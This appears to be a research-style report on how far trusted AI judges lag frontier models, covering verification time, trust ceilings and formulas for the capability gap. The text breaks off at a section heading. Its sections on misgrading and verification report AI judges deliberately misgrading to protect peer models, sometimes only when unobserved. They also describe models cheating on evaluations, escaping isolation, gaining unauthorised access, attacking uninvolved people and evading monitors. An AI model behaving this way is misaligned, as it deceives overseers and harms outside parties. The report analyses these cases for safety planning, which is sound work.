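# Projecting how far trusted AI judges fall behind frontier models

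## Trusted judges, frontier policies and three ways to measure the gap

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the output of another AI model. Developers use judges to grade answers, compare models and provide feedback for training new ones, mostly because a judge is far cheaper and faster than a human expert. A developer that doubts its newest model's honesty may use only older models, which it has had time to verify, as judges. The strongest models keep improving while verification is under way, so the judge is usually weaker than the model it grades.

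The model being judged is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the rule a system uses to pick its next action. Here the policy is always the newest frontier model, meaning the most capable model the developer has.

### What a judge does

The simplest judge is an ordinary language model that is given a question, one or more answers and a list of criteria, and asked for a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: the judge may score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, pick the better of two answers, or score an answer against a reference answer, which helps where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable. Comparison is the usual way to collect preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while grading against a rubric needs individual scores that mean the same thing from one answer to the next.

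A reward model is a more specialised kind of judge. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), it learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers to give any answer a single score, usually without an explanation. During training, the policy produces answers, the reward model's scores serve as the reward, and the policy becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly.

Errors matter more in this use because training fits the policy to the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. Playing Atari games is very different from doing the research a frontier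 model would be graded on, but a trusted judge that stays in service for months while a policy trains against it is also a frozen target.

### Honest error and deliberate misgrading

A judge makes an honest error when it gives the best verdict it can and the verdict is wrong. Such errors are common. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks a little over 80% of the time. It also lists known biases: verdicts on a pair of answers shift with the order of the two, and judges favour text they wrote themselves, perhaps because it is familiar. Consistent judges can also be inaccurate. In one case, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's scores.

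A judge may also misgrade deliberately, returning a false verdict that serves some other end when it could return the right one. Until recently this was mostly a theoretical worry, but *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) produced it in the laboratory. In one task, a model had to score twenty outputs of another AI agent against a standard benchmark, and the agent would face removal from service if it fell below a threshold. The experimenters chose outputs that deserved to fail and checked whether the grading model invented a passing score. Nobody had asked the model to protect the other agent; it had only information about their past dealings. All eight models protected peers in some way, and one of the ways was to put errors into their responses. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Fortune, 2026) reported that some models appeared to grade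 accurately when they thought humans were watching and to fudge the scores when they thought no one was.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also found that models shielded a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI agent facing shutdown, so loyalty among AIs probably doesn't explain the effect, and nobody has yet established what does. For a developer choosing a judge, the cause matters less than the fact that a capable model can misgrade in another model's favour without being told to.

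Some cases fall in between. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe several times, changing only the sentence in the instructions that described what would follow from the scores. The model under evaluation would be retrained, permanently shut down or released to millions of users. The judges tended to become more lenient. In the largest shift, one judge's detection of borderline harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning for 4,560 verdicts found no mention of the consequences. Most of the shifts were smaller, and the headline count (58 of 72 comparisons) includes cases with no change as well as those with more leniency. Still, the error favours the policy and leaves no trace in the reasoning, so calling it honest seems generous. A developer can at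 least keep the consequences out of the judge's instructions.

A *trusted judge* is a judge for which there is strong evidence that it will not misgrade on purpose, either because it is too weak to plan a deception or because it has passed long testing. Trust here covers only deliberate misgrading, so a trusted judge can still be biased, careless or not capable enough for the task. An untrusted model may be honest, but the developer lacks strong evidence that it is. The newest model is nearly always untrusted. Using it as the judge would also mean that it grades its own work, so any hidden flaw in the policy would be in the judge as well.

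Actual practice is looser than the rule. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, notes that Anthropic used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure, and that the company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a similar critique of the document for a later model, objects that the evaluators came mostly from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic does use older models for some oversight. Its internal monitors in mid-2026 were Opus 4.6 and 4.8, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, though cost could explain that choice as well as trust.

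### What the rule costs

The *accuracy cost* is the judging accuracy that the developer loses by using its newest trusted judge in place of a judge of the frontier generation:

accuracy cost = accuracy of a frontier-generation judge − accuracy of the newest trusted judge

Both judges grade the same outputs of the same policy, and the comparison assumes that the frontier-generation judge grades honestly. Suppose it would get 88 verdicts in 100 right and the trusted judge gets 81. The accuracy loss is 7 percentage points. Not all 19 of the trusted judge's errors are due to the rule, since the stronger judge would have made 12 errors itself. The loss could in principle be negative, if the newest model's bias toward its own text caused more errors than the older model's lower capability. Measuring the loss requires ground-truth labels, which are verdicts known to be right because an expert or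 a mechanical check supplied them.

A single accuracy figure doesn't separate how well a judge handles correct answers from how well it handles wrong ones, a distinction that matters a great deal later in this report. Suppose a judge sees ten answers, eight correct and two wrong, and it accepts seven of the correct answers and rejects one of the wrong ones. Its *acceptance rate* (true positive rate) is the share of correct answers it accepts, here 7/8 or 87.5%. Its *error-detection rate* (true negative rate) is the share of wrong answers it rejects, here 1/2 or 50%. Its accuracy is 80%, because it judged eight of the ten answers correctly.

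A judge that accepts every answer would still have a plain accuracy of 80%, because eight of the ten answers are correct, but its error-detection rate would be zero. As the policy improves and its wrong answers become rarer, this judge's plain accuracy rises even though it still catches no errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance and error-detection rates. Balanced accuracy is about 69% for the first judge and 50% for the one that accepts everything, the same as a coin toss. The distinction matters for old judges because, in the paper's experiments, a stronger policy mainly lowered the error-detection rate and left the acceptance rate roughly unchanged.

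### Months, generations and points

One can measure the distance between the newest trusted judge and the frontier policy in months, model generations or points on a capability scale. The first two units measure the *lag*, which is the age difference between the two models. The third measures the *capability gap* (D), which is the difference in their capability scores.

People slide between these units easily, and the slide is harmless only while progress is steady. Imagine a developer that takes exactly twelve months to verify each model. It releases a new model every six months for two years, then every three months. The frontier gains 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. (The figures are invented.)

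| Time | Frontier policy | Newest trusted judge | Lag in months | Lag in generations | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 110 | 100 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| End of year 2 | 130 | 110 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| End of year 3 | 170 | 130 | 12 | 4 | 40 |

The verification team's judge is twelve months old every time, so the lag in months is constant. Measured in generations, the lag holds steady and then doubles, only because releases come more often. Measured in points, the gap doubles every year. The gap in points is the most informative of the three measures about accuracy, because a judge's difficulties come from what the policy can do and the judge cannot, and the lag in months matters only indirectly.

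Two scales for measuring capability in points are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on 41 benchmarks (according to Epoch AI's current description) into one number for general capability. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with about a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete.

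Elo ratings, which come from chess, are calculated from players' wins and losses against each other rather than from test scores. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rate language models this way, using games between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it.

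Points on the two scales are not equivalent, and both scales measure general capability, which is only a proxy for skill at judging. The index can also overrate a model tuned to popular benchmarks and underrate a specialist that excels in its own field. For example, a model built for checking proofs might be a much better judge of mathematics than its index score suggests.

### Where the question came from

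Two papers from 2018 developed in detail the existing idea that one generation of AI could help supervise the next. Leike's group proposed *recursive reward modelling* for tasks too hard for people to evaluate unaided. People train a first agent on their own feedback, then use it to help them evaluate a second, more capable agent, and so on. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, they would first train helpers that summarise the plot and check the prose. The scheme relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's small mistakes would grow or shrink as each agent helped to train the next.

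*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a closely related method, *iterated amplification*. A human expert breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer those, and the expert combines the results. The model then learns to produce these combined answers itself, so its copies are more useful to the expert in the next round. The model learned almost as quickly as one with access to the right answers, but the experiments covered only five toy problems and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human expert.

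Engels and colleagues group these and later proposals as *nested oversight*. Trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. None of these proposals accounts for how long each step takes. In recursive reward modelling, the helper is one step behind by construction, and in amplification it is the current model itself. In nested oversight, a model that passes its step is promptly available for the next, and the designer chooses how many steps to take. But if each promotion takes months of verification while the frontier moves on, the designer can't choose how large the steps are.

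The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates for how this gap might grow. In April 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses a model, Agent-2, to help monitor the stronger Agent-3. The company tries to verify that Agent-3 is aligned, gets inconclusive results, and uses it on the next generation anyway. By September, Agent-3 is struggling to oversee Agent-4, which is much more capable and has a good sense of how to look good to its overseer. The scenario's forecasters have since pushed back their median date for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding by a year and a half, but the problem of a model overseeing a more capable successor does not depend on the dates.

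Quantitative treatments are recent. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) models an "oversight race" in which people depend on AI help to supervise AI, and lose that help if supervision falls too far behind. But it tracks the shares of cooperative and uncooperative work in AI development, and has no term for a judge's age.

Projecting the accuracy loss requires three quantities: the verification time V, from when a model becomes available to when it is accepted as a trusted judge; the frontier growth rate g, in capability points per year; and the accuracy lost per point of gap. In the simplest case, the loss is the product of the three. With a verification time of nine months and growth of 12 points a year, the trusted judge is 9 points behind the frontier. If each point of gap lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the loss is 4.5 percentage points, and doubling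 the growth rate doubles it to 9. This calculation assumes that accuracy falls linearly with the gap and that every model takes equally long to verify, and there are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

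## How a model comes to be trusted as a judge, and how long that takes

Verification time has the least data behind it of the three quantities in the projection. No AI developer appears to publish which models it trusts or when they became trusted, so any figure for V is inferred from how long the work seems to take.

How a model comes to be trusted as a judge, and how long that takes, depends on what the developer accepts as grounds for trust. The developer can show that the model is too weak to scheme, test how it behaves, wait for a record of good conduct, or look inside it for signs of dishonesty. Only the first comes close to giving a firm answer today, and the strongest models are becoming too capable for it to apply.

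### Too weak to scheme

A model schemes if it pursues a hidden goal and behaves well only while doing so helps that goal. A scheming judge might grade honestly for months and then pass one bad answer when it matters. It would need strategic reasoning to work out that waiting is worthwhile, and knowledge of its own situation, such as how it is trained and which of its outputs people read.

Testers can measure both abilities with a multiple-choice quiz. They train the model on some of the questions and score it on the rest. The training makes it hard for the model to hide what it can do, so if it still does badly, it is very unlikely to be carrying out a plan that needs those abilities.

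The quiz is easy to run, and its evidence is strong where it applies. It is harder to write good questions and decide how low a score is low enough, and nobody has settled on a threshold. The quiz also covers only planned deception. A model could fail every strategy question and still drift towards leniency, as the judges in the experiment by Gupta's group did.

The larger difficulty is that a model earns trust here by doing badly. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it is hostile, drew out the consequence in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models:

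1. Trusting a model requires strong evidence that it is not scheming.
2. The only reliable evidence available is that it couldn't scheme if it tried.
3. That evidence gets weaker as models become more capable.
4. So above some level of capability, no model can earn trust, however long the developer spends on it.

That level is the trust ceiling. V is weeks or months below it but has no finite value above it, so the newest trusted judge stays the same while the frontier advances.

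The argument doesn't assume that capable models scheme. A model above the ceiling may be honest, but the developer can't tell. The argument's weak point is its second step, as the 2023 version acknowledged, because a reliable way to show that a capable model is honest would remove the ceiling.

Two developments since then have made the quiz less reassuring. It was designed for models that had to plan silently, within the single pass through the network that produces each piece of text. Models that reason at length can now spread a plan over many steps, although people can check any steps the model writes down. Silent reasoning has also improved. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes,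 according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Mathematics differs from scheming, but this result weakens the argument that such a model can be trusted because it is unable to scheme.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capability has also become harder to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran into one form of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. An argument from inability needs an upper limit on what the model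 can do, and a score that changes this much with the scoring rule doesn't provide one.

### Good behaviour under test

If a developer cannot show that a model is unable to cause harm, it can try to show that the model behaves well. In a behavioural audit, testers put the model in situations where misbehaving would be easy or useful, and record what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, whether it declines to exploit a planted opportunity during hard security problems, and whether it deceives users in coding work. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation company, also ran their own alignment tests. For a judge, the natural test is a grading task like the one in the peer-preservation experiments.

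Audits are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One clear case of deliberate misgrading is enough to show that a model can't be trusted as a judge, but even a thousand honest verdicts are evidence only about situations like those tested, and the developer wants to know how the model will grade in all the others.

That difference widens when models suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. It may have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

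A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how weak. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model would misgrade on purpose at 20%. It runs a test that catches such a model nine times in ten and that an honest model always passes. If the model passes, the probability that it is dishonest falls from 20% to about 2.4%:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

Now suppose a dishonest model recognises the test 96% of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It passes with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.964. The same clean result then lowers the probability of dishonesty only to 19.4%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

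More tests help if the model's chance of recognising each one is independent of the others. About 63 of them would then give as much evidence as the single unrecognised test, because 0.964 to the power of 63 is about 0.1. Test awareness would then slow verification but not prevent it. But independence is a generous assumption, because tests by the same team tend to look alike, and a model that spots one will probably spot the next.

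How much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour is in dispute. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick test, which they call very tentative, of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

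Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found an apparently opposite pattern, with all six models in their study doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. These results don't suggest that the models behaved better because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing for did. The right objective raised its success rate and a wrong one lowered it.

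The two results may be compatible, because the added line in peralice's test revealed part of the objective, measuring agent behaviour, as well as the fact of a test. If so, an auditor should worry less about whether the model suspects a test than about whether it can guess the test's purpose. A judge can probably guess the purpose when it is given an obviously wrong answer and a reason to approve it.

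Even close study of a single model may not settle whether to trust it. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. But they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Those explanations have opposite implications for trust.

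Asking the model doesn't resolve it either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the incident in simulation. The model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but weaker results.

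### A clean record

Time in service shows how a model behaves on real work, without the artificiality of tests. If a judge has graded for a year and spot checks have never caught it misgrading on purpose, that is some evidence that it can be trusted.

If n independent checks find no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out deliberate misgrading at a rate of one verdict in 10,000 or more, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 checked verdicts with no case of it. Each check needs a ground-truth label, and someone has to decide whether any wrong verdict was an honest error. A scheming judge that waits for one important case before misgrading would still pass all 30,000 checks.

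A clean record is also only as reliable as the search for failures behind it. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August. For seven months, the record looked cleaner than it was. The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that Anthropic used as internal monitors in mid-2026. The incident isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 grades dishonestly, because the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the test was misconfigured.

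The main constraint is calendar time, which adding staff can't shorten. Better models are released while a model is still accumulating a track record, so a judge trusted on the basis of that record is necessarily older than the frontier models.

As models improve, a clean record also becomes weaker evidence of good behavior, because they could more easily have kept misbehavior out of it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of the institute's simulations, models tried to escape a restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made in the weakest environment, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reported.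 The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected successes made up about 16% of all runs. The testers had also switched off its safeguards.

### Looking inside

The remaining approach is to examine the model's internal computations, on the theory that a model can control its words more easily than the computations that produce them. This is the best candidate for removing the trust ceiling, because an inspection that reliably detected an intention to deceive would work as well on a capable model as on a weak one.

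Anthropic already uses inspection in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the audited model's internal states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores, from 1 to 10, how far the audited model privately treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings tie that belief to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

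Readings like these can catch awareness that the model never voices, and what models voice is an unreliable sign of what they notice. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The drop could mean that the newer model was less suspicious or just that it mentioned its suspicions less often.

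But inspection has not yet shown whether a model is honest. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness shapes a choice and reports hardly anything about whether the choices get better or worse, which a developer would need to know before trusting the model. The method is also circular, because a model does the scoring and the developer needs some reason to trust that model first.

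Inspection may not keep up either. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature on five sources of evidence about a model, including its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internals. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

### How long the work takes

Developers publish their release procedures, but these may be a poor guide to V. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, as the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains. Before employees can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it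 is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outsiders for the most capable models, and reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use.

None of these reviews establishes that a model can be trusted as a judge. OpenAI still monitors everything its frontier models do in internal use after they pass the first review. The company says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, which is also when a developer most needs a judge for its new model.

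Outside testing gives firmer dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that testers and developers have disclosed. METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and spent three of those weeks evaluating it. Later periods on the list are shorter, but the testers and their tasks differ, so the figures don't show a clear trend.

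In July 2026 some testers also told reporters that they were getting days to test models where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single access point with a usage cap, which they reached before they could finish a large evaluation. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

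A short window before release may mean that the tester stopped before reaching a conclusion, so it doesn't imply a short V. Investigations with no launch date took much longer. UK AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, the same day as the institute's own study. In July a research model at OpenAI broke out of its isolation and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's report took about seven weeks. METR's broader risk reviews, listed in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, ran from February to March and from August to October.

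| Work | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5 (2025) | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 (2026) | 8 days | miclchen |
| OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach (2026) | about 7 weeks | 日本時事新聞 |
| Anthropic's assessment of the Mythos 5 incident (2026) | about 11 weeks | Anthropic |
| METR's risk assessment exercises (2026) | up to 2 and 3 months | *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* |

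The longer figures measure the time from a first report or response to publication, so they include writing, review and waiting. They are also for narrower questions than whether a model can be trusted as a judge. The Mythos 5 assessment took eleven weeks to examine one model's conduct in one kind of situation, and it left the cause of the better behaviour of that model's successors in dispute.

### What could shorten it

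Automation is the obvious candidate because so much of an audit is reading. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The company published the results on 9 September, within about six weeks of its original disclosure, which is too little time for any team of people to read 9.2 million transcripts.

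The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and the company already knew about every case in it, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for misbehaviour that nobody has yet recognised. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude also raises the problem that trusted judges are supposed to solve, and if the auditor has to be a trusted model, it lags behind the frontier too.

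Automation has helped more with detecting problems than with understanding them. According to 日本時事新聞, when a research agent at OpenAI reached the internet through a flaw in September 2026, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Finding the cause and fixing the flaw took until 1 October, eleven days after the event. If V consists mostly of this slower work, faster detection will not shorten it much.

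Starting earlier would also help. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training because a misaligned model could do harm long before its release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, announced on-site work by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which could spare them from rushing to get access before a launch. Testing during training shortens V only if the findings still hold for the finished model, and further training can change a model's behaviour.

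Developers could save the most time by testing only whether a model can be trusted to judge, and skipping the general question of its aims. They could mix answers with known errors into the judge's ordinary work and count how many it accepts. A model would find this test much harder to recognise than a staged temptation, because grading a planted answer looks just like grading a real one. Even the newest model could then qualify within weeks, and most of the lag would disappear.

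But the planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated the examples. The problem is worse when judging frontier research, because nobody on the testing team would know how to plant the most dangerous errors.

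Some people in AI control doubt that any company will ever clearly separate the models it trusts from those it doesn't. They expect test results to be ambiguous, staff to disagree about them, and the company to be reluctant to announce that its newest product has failed. Current practice partly supports this view. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. If the doubters are right, V is better understood as a standard that outsiders can hold a developer to than as a date the developer will reach.

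Three values of V are reasonable as a standard. One month is about how long an outside tester gets before a release, and it would be enough if the model were trusted only to judge and the planted errors were good ones. Three months allows time for an alignment investigation like the one into Mythos 5. Eight months is the time between the January incident and Anthropic's published assessment of it, so a developer would have to wait about that long for a record that could expose that kind of failure. If the frontier gains 12 points a year, as in the earlier example, the newest trusted judge would be 1, 3 or 8 points behind. All three values assume that the model is below the trust ceiling or that someone has found a way to remove the ceiling.

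## When the lag stays constant and when it grows

Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and needs nine months to verify each one. If the developer starts verifying each model as soon as it is available and works on several at once, the newest trusted judge stays three generations behind the frontier rather than falling further behind with each release.

The formulas in this section are original to this report. They use the verification time V, the frontier growth rate g and the release interval R, which is the time between successive frontier models. The running example holds V at 9 months, R at 3 months and g at 14 points a year unless stated otherwise. Nine months is slightly longer than Anthropic took to find and assess the January incident. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also uses this figure, tentatively suggesting that companies should use a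 model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. That rule applies to the models that do the research, not the ones that judge it, but it would create the same kind of lag.

### Verifying several models at once

Take month 12, when a new frontier model comes out. A judge that has had nine months of verification must date from month 3 or earlier. The models from months 6 and 9 are still being tested, and work on the new one is just starting. So the judge is three releases behind. Three months later there is a newer frontier model and a newer judge, and the distance is the same. On average:

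lag in months = V = 9

lag in generations = V / R = 9 / 3 = 3

capability gap = g × V = 14 × 9/12 = 10.5 points

If V is not a multiple of R, the lag varies around these averages. With a ten-month verification time, the judge would be three generations behind two-thirds of the time and four generations behind the rest of the time.

When V is much longer than R, the developer needs more staff, but the gap between its judge and the frontier is no larger. In the example, the developer is verifying three models at any time, so it needs three teams. If it released a model every month while the frontier still gained 14 points a year, it would need nine teams and its judge would be nine generations behind, but the gap would still be 10.5 points.

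A fixed delay has a similarly limited effect in a model of AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put a 60-day wait into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The wait pushed back the forecast arrival of superintelligence by about four months, because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind.

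The formulas assume that verification starts when the developer first has the model. If it starts at public release, the judge is further behind. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. If those points are comparable to the ones used here, waiting for public release would widen the gap from 10.5 points to about 15.5.

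### One team and a queue

Now suppose the developer has a single verification team, which takes every model in the order of release. (V here counts only the months of work, and time in the queue comes on top.) Every nine months the team finishes one model, and the judge improves by one generation, or 3.5 points. The frontier gains three generations in those nine months, or 10.5 points. So the gap widens by 7 points every nine months:

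growth of the gap = g × (1 − R/V) = 14 × (1 − 3/9) ≈ 9.3 points a year

This formula applies only when V is longer than R. A team that finishes each model before the next one arrives has no queue.

The team can keep the lag from growing, without hiring anyone, if it starts on the newest available model each time it finishes one and skips those in between. A judge is then about V months old when the team accepts it, and it stays the newest trusted judge until the team finishes another, V months later. The lag therefore stays between about V and 2V months. The table shows the lag under the three policies from month 18, assuming the first model came out in month 0.

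| Month | Gap, models in parallel | Gap, one team taking every model | Gap, one team skipping to the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 21 | 14 |
| 24 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 |
| 27 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 10.5 |

The gap for the team that takes every model stops growing briefly in month 27 because the team finishes a model then. A second team that skips models in the same way, starting half a cycle later, would keep the lag to about 1.5V at most.

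Engineers have a well-developed theory of this problem, because a remote monitor that receives sensor readings over a slow network also depends on old information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, survey results on the age of the newest reading to have arrived. If a single channel sends a fresh reading as soon as the previous one gets through, the average age is at least 1.5 times the average sending time, and exactly 1.5 times if the sending time never varies. For the skipping team, that is a judge with an average age of 13.5 months. (The average lag in the table is 12 months, because the newest frontier model is itself 1.5 months old on average.)

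The judge's average age increases further when verification times vary. If verification still averaged nine months but varied as much as the standard random model of service times assumes, the judge's average age would rise to 2V, or 18 months. A few very long verifications raise the average more than the short ones lower it, because the old judge stays in service until each verification ends.

The theory also implies that dropping the current model whenever a newer one comes out is a bad policy, though a tempting one. If verification takes nine months and a new model comes out every three, the team would never finish verifying any of them. Irregular releases would hardly help. If they came at random, three months apart on average, then by a formula in the survey by Yates and colleagues, only about 5% of verifications would be completed, and the judge would be about five years old on average.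 A developer under pressure to test whatever it is about to launch could easily end up following this policy.

### Verification that takes longer for newer models

Enough teams will remove a queue, but they can't hold the gap constant if the work on each model keeps getting longer. Suppose each later year of release adds v years to verification. Two models released a year apart then become trusted judges 1 + v years apart. Over one calendar year, the judge's release date advances by only 1/(1 + v) years while the frontier's advances by a full year, so the lag grows by the difference:

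growth of the lag = 1 − 1/(1 + v) = v/(1 + v) years per year

With v = 0.5, a model released today takes nine months to verify and one released a year from now takes fifteen. The first becomes a trusted judge in month 9 and the second in month 27. Between those dates the lag grows from 9 months to 15, or four months per year, and the gap widens by about 4.7 points a year. The lag grows more slowly than the verification time because the judge in use at any time was released earlier, when verification was quicker.

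There are good reasons to expect v to be positive. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum testing period that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. She argues for raising it because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, writes that Amodei's proposed wait could also become much longer than 90 days. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that may grow.

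These waiting periods are weak evidence of how long it takes to establish trust, but they give a sense of scale. If the minimum rose from 10 days to 90 over two years of releases, v would be about 0.11 and the lag would grow by about 36 days a year. At 14 points a year, that is 1.4 more points of lag each year, which a developer might not notice.

V also gets longer when models saturate the existing tests and a team has to write new ones before it can start testing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, so they could no longer measure improvement.

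The formula also applies when verification time falls. If automation cut verification time by three months for each later year of release (v = −0.25), the lag would shrink by four months a year. That couldn't last long, because V would reach zero after three years of releases.

### A trust ceiling

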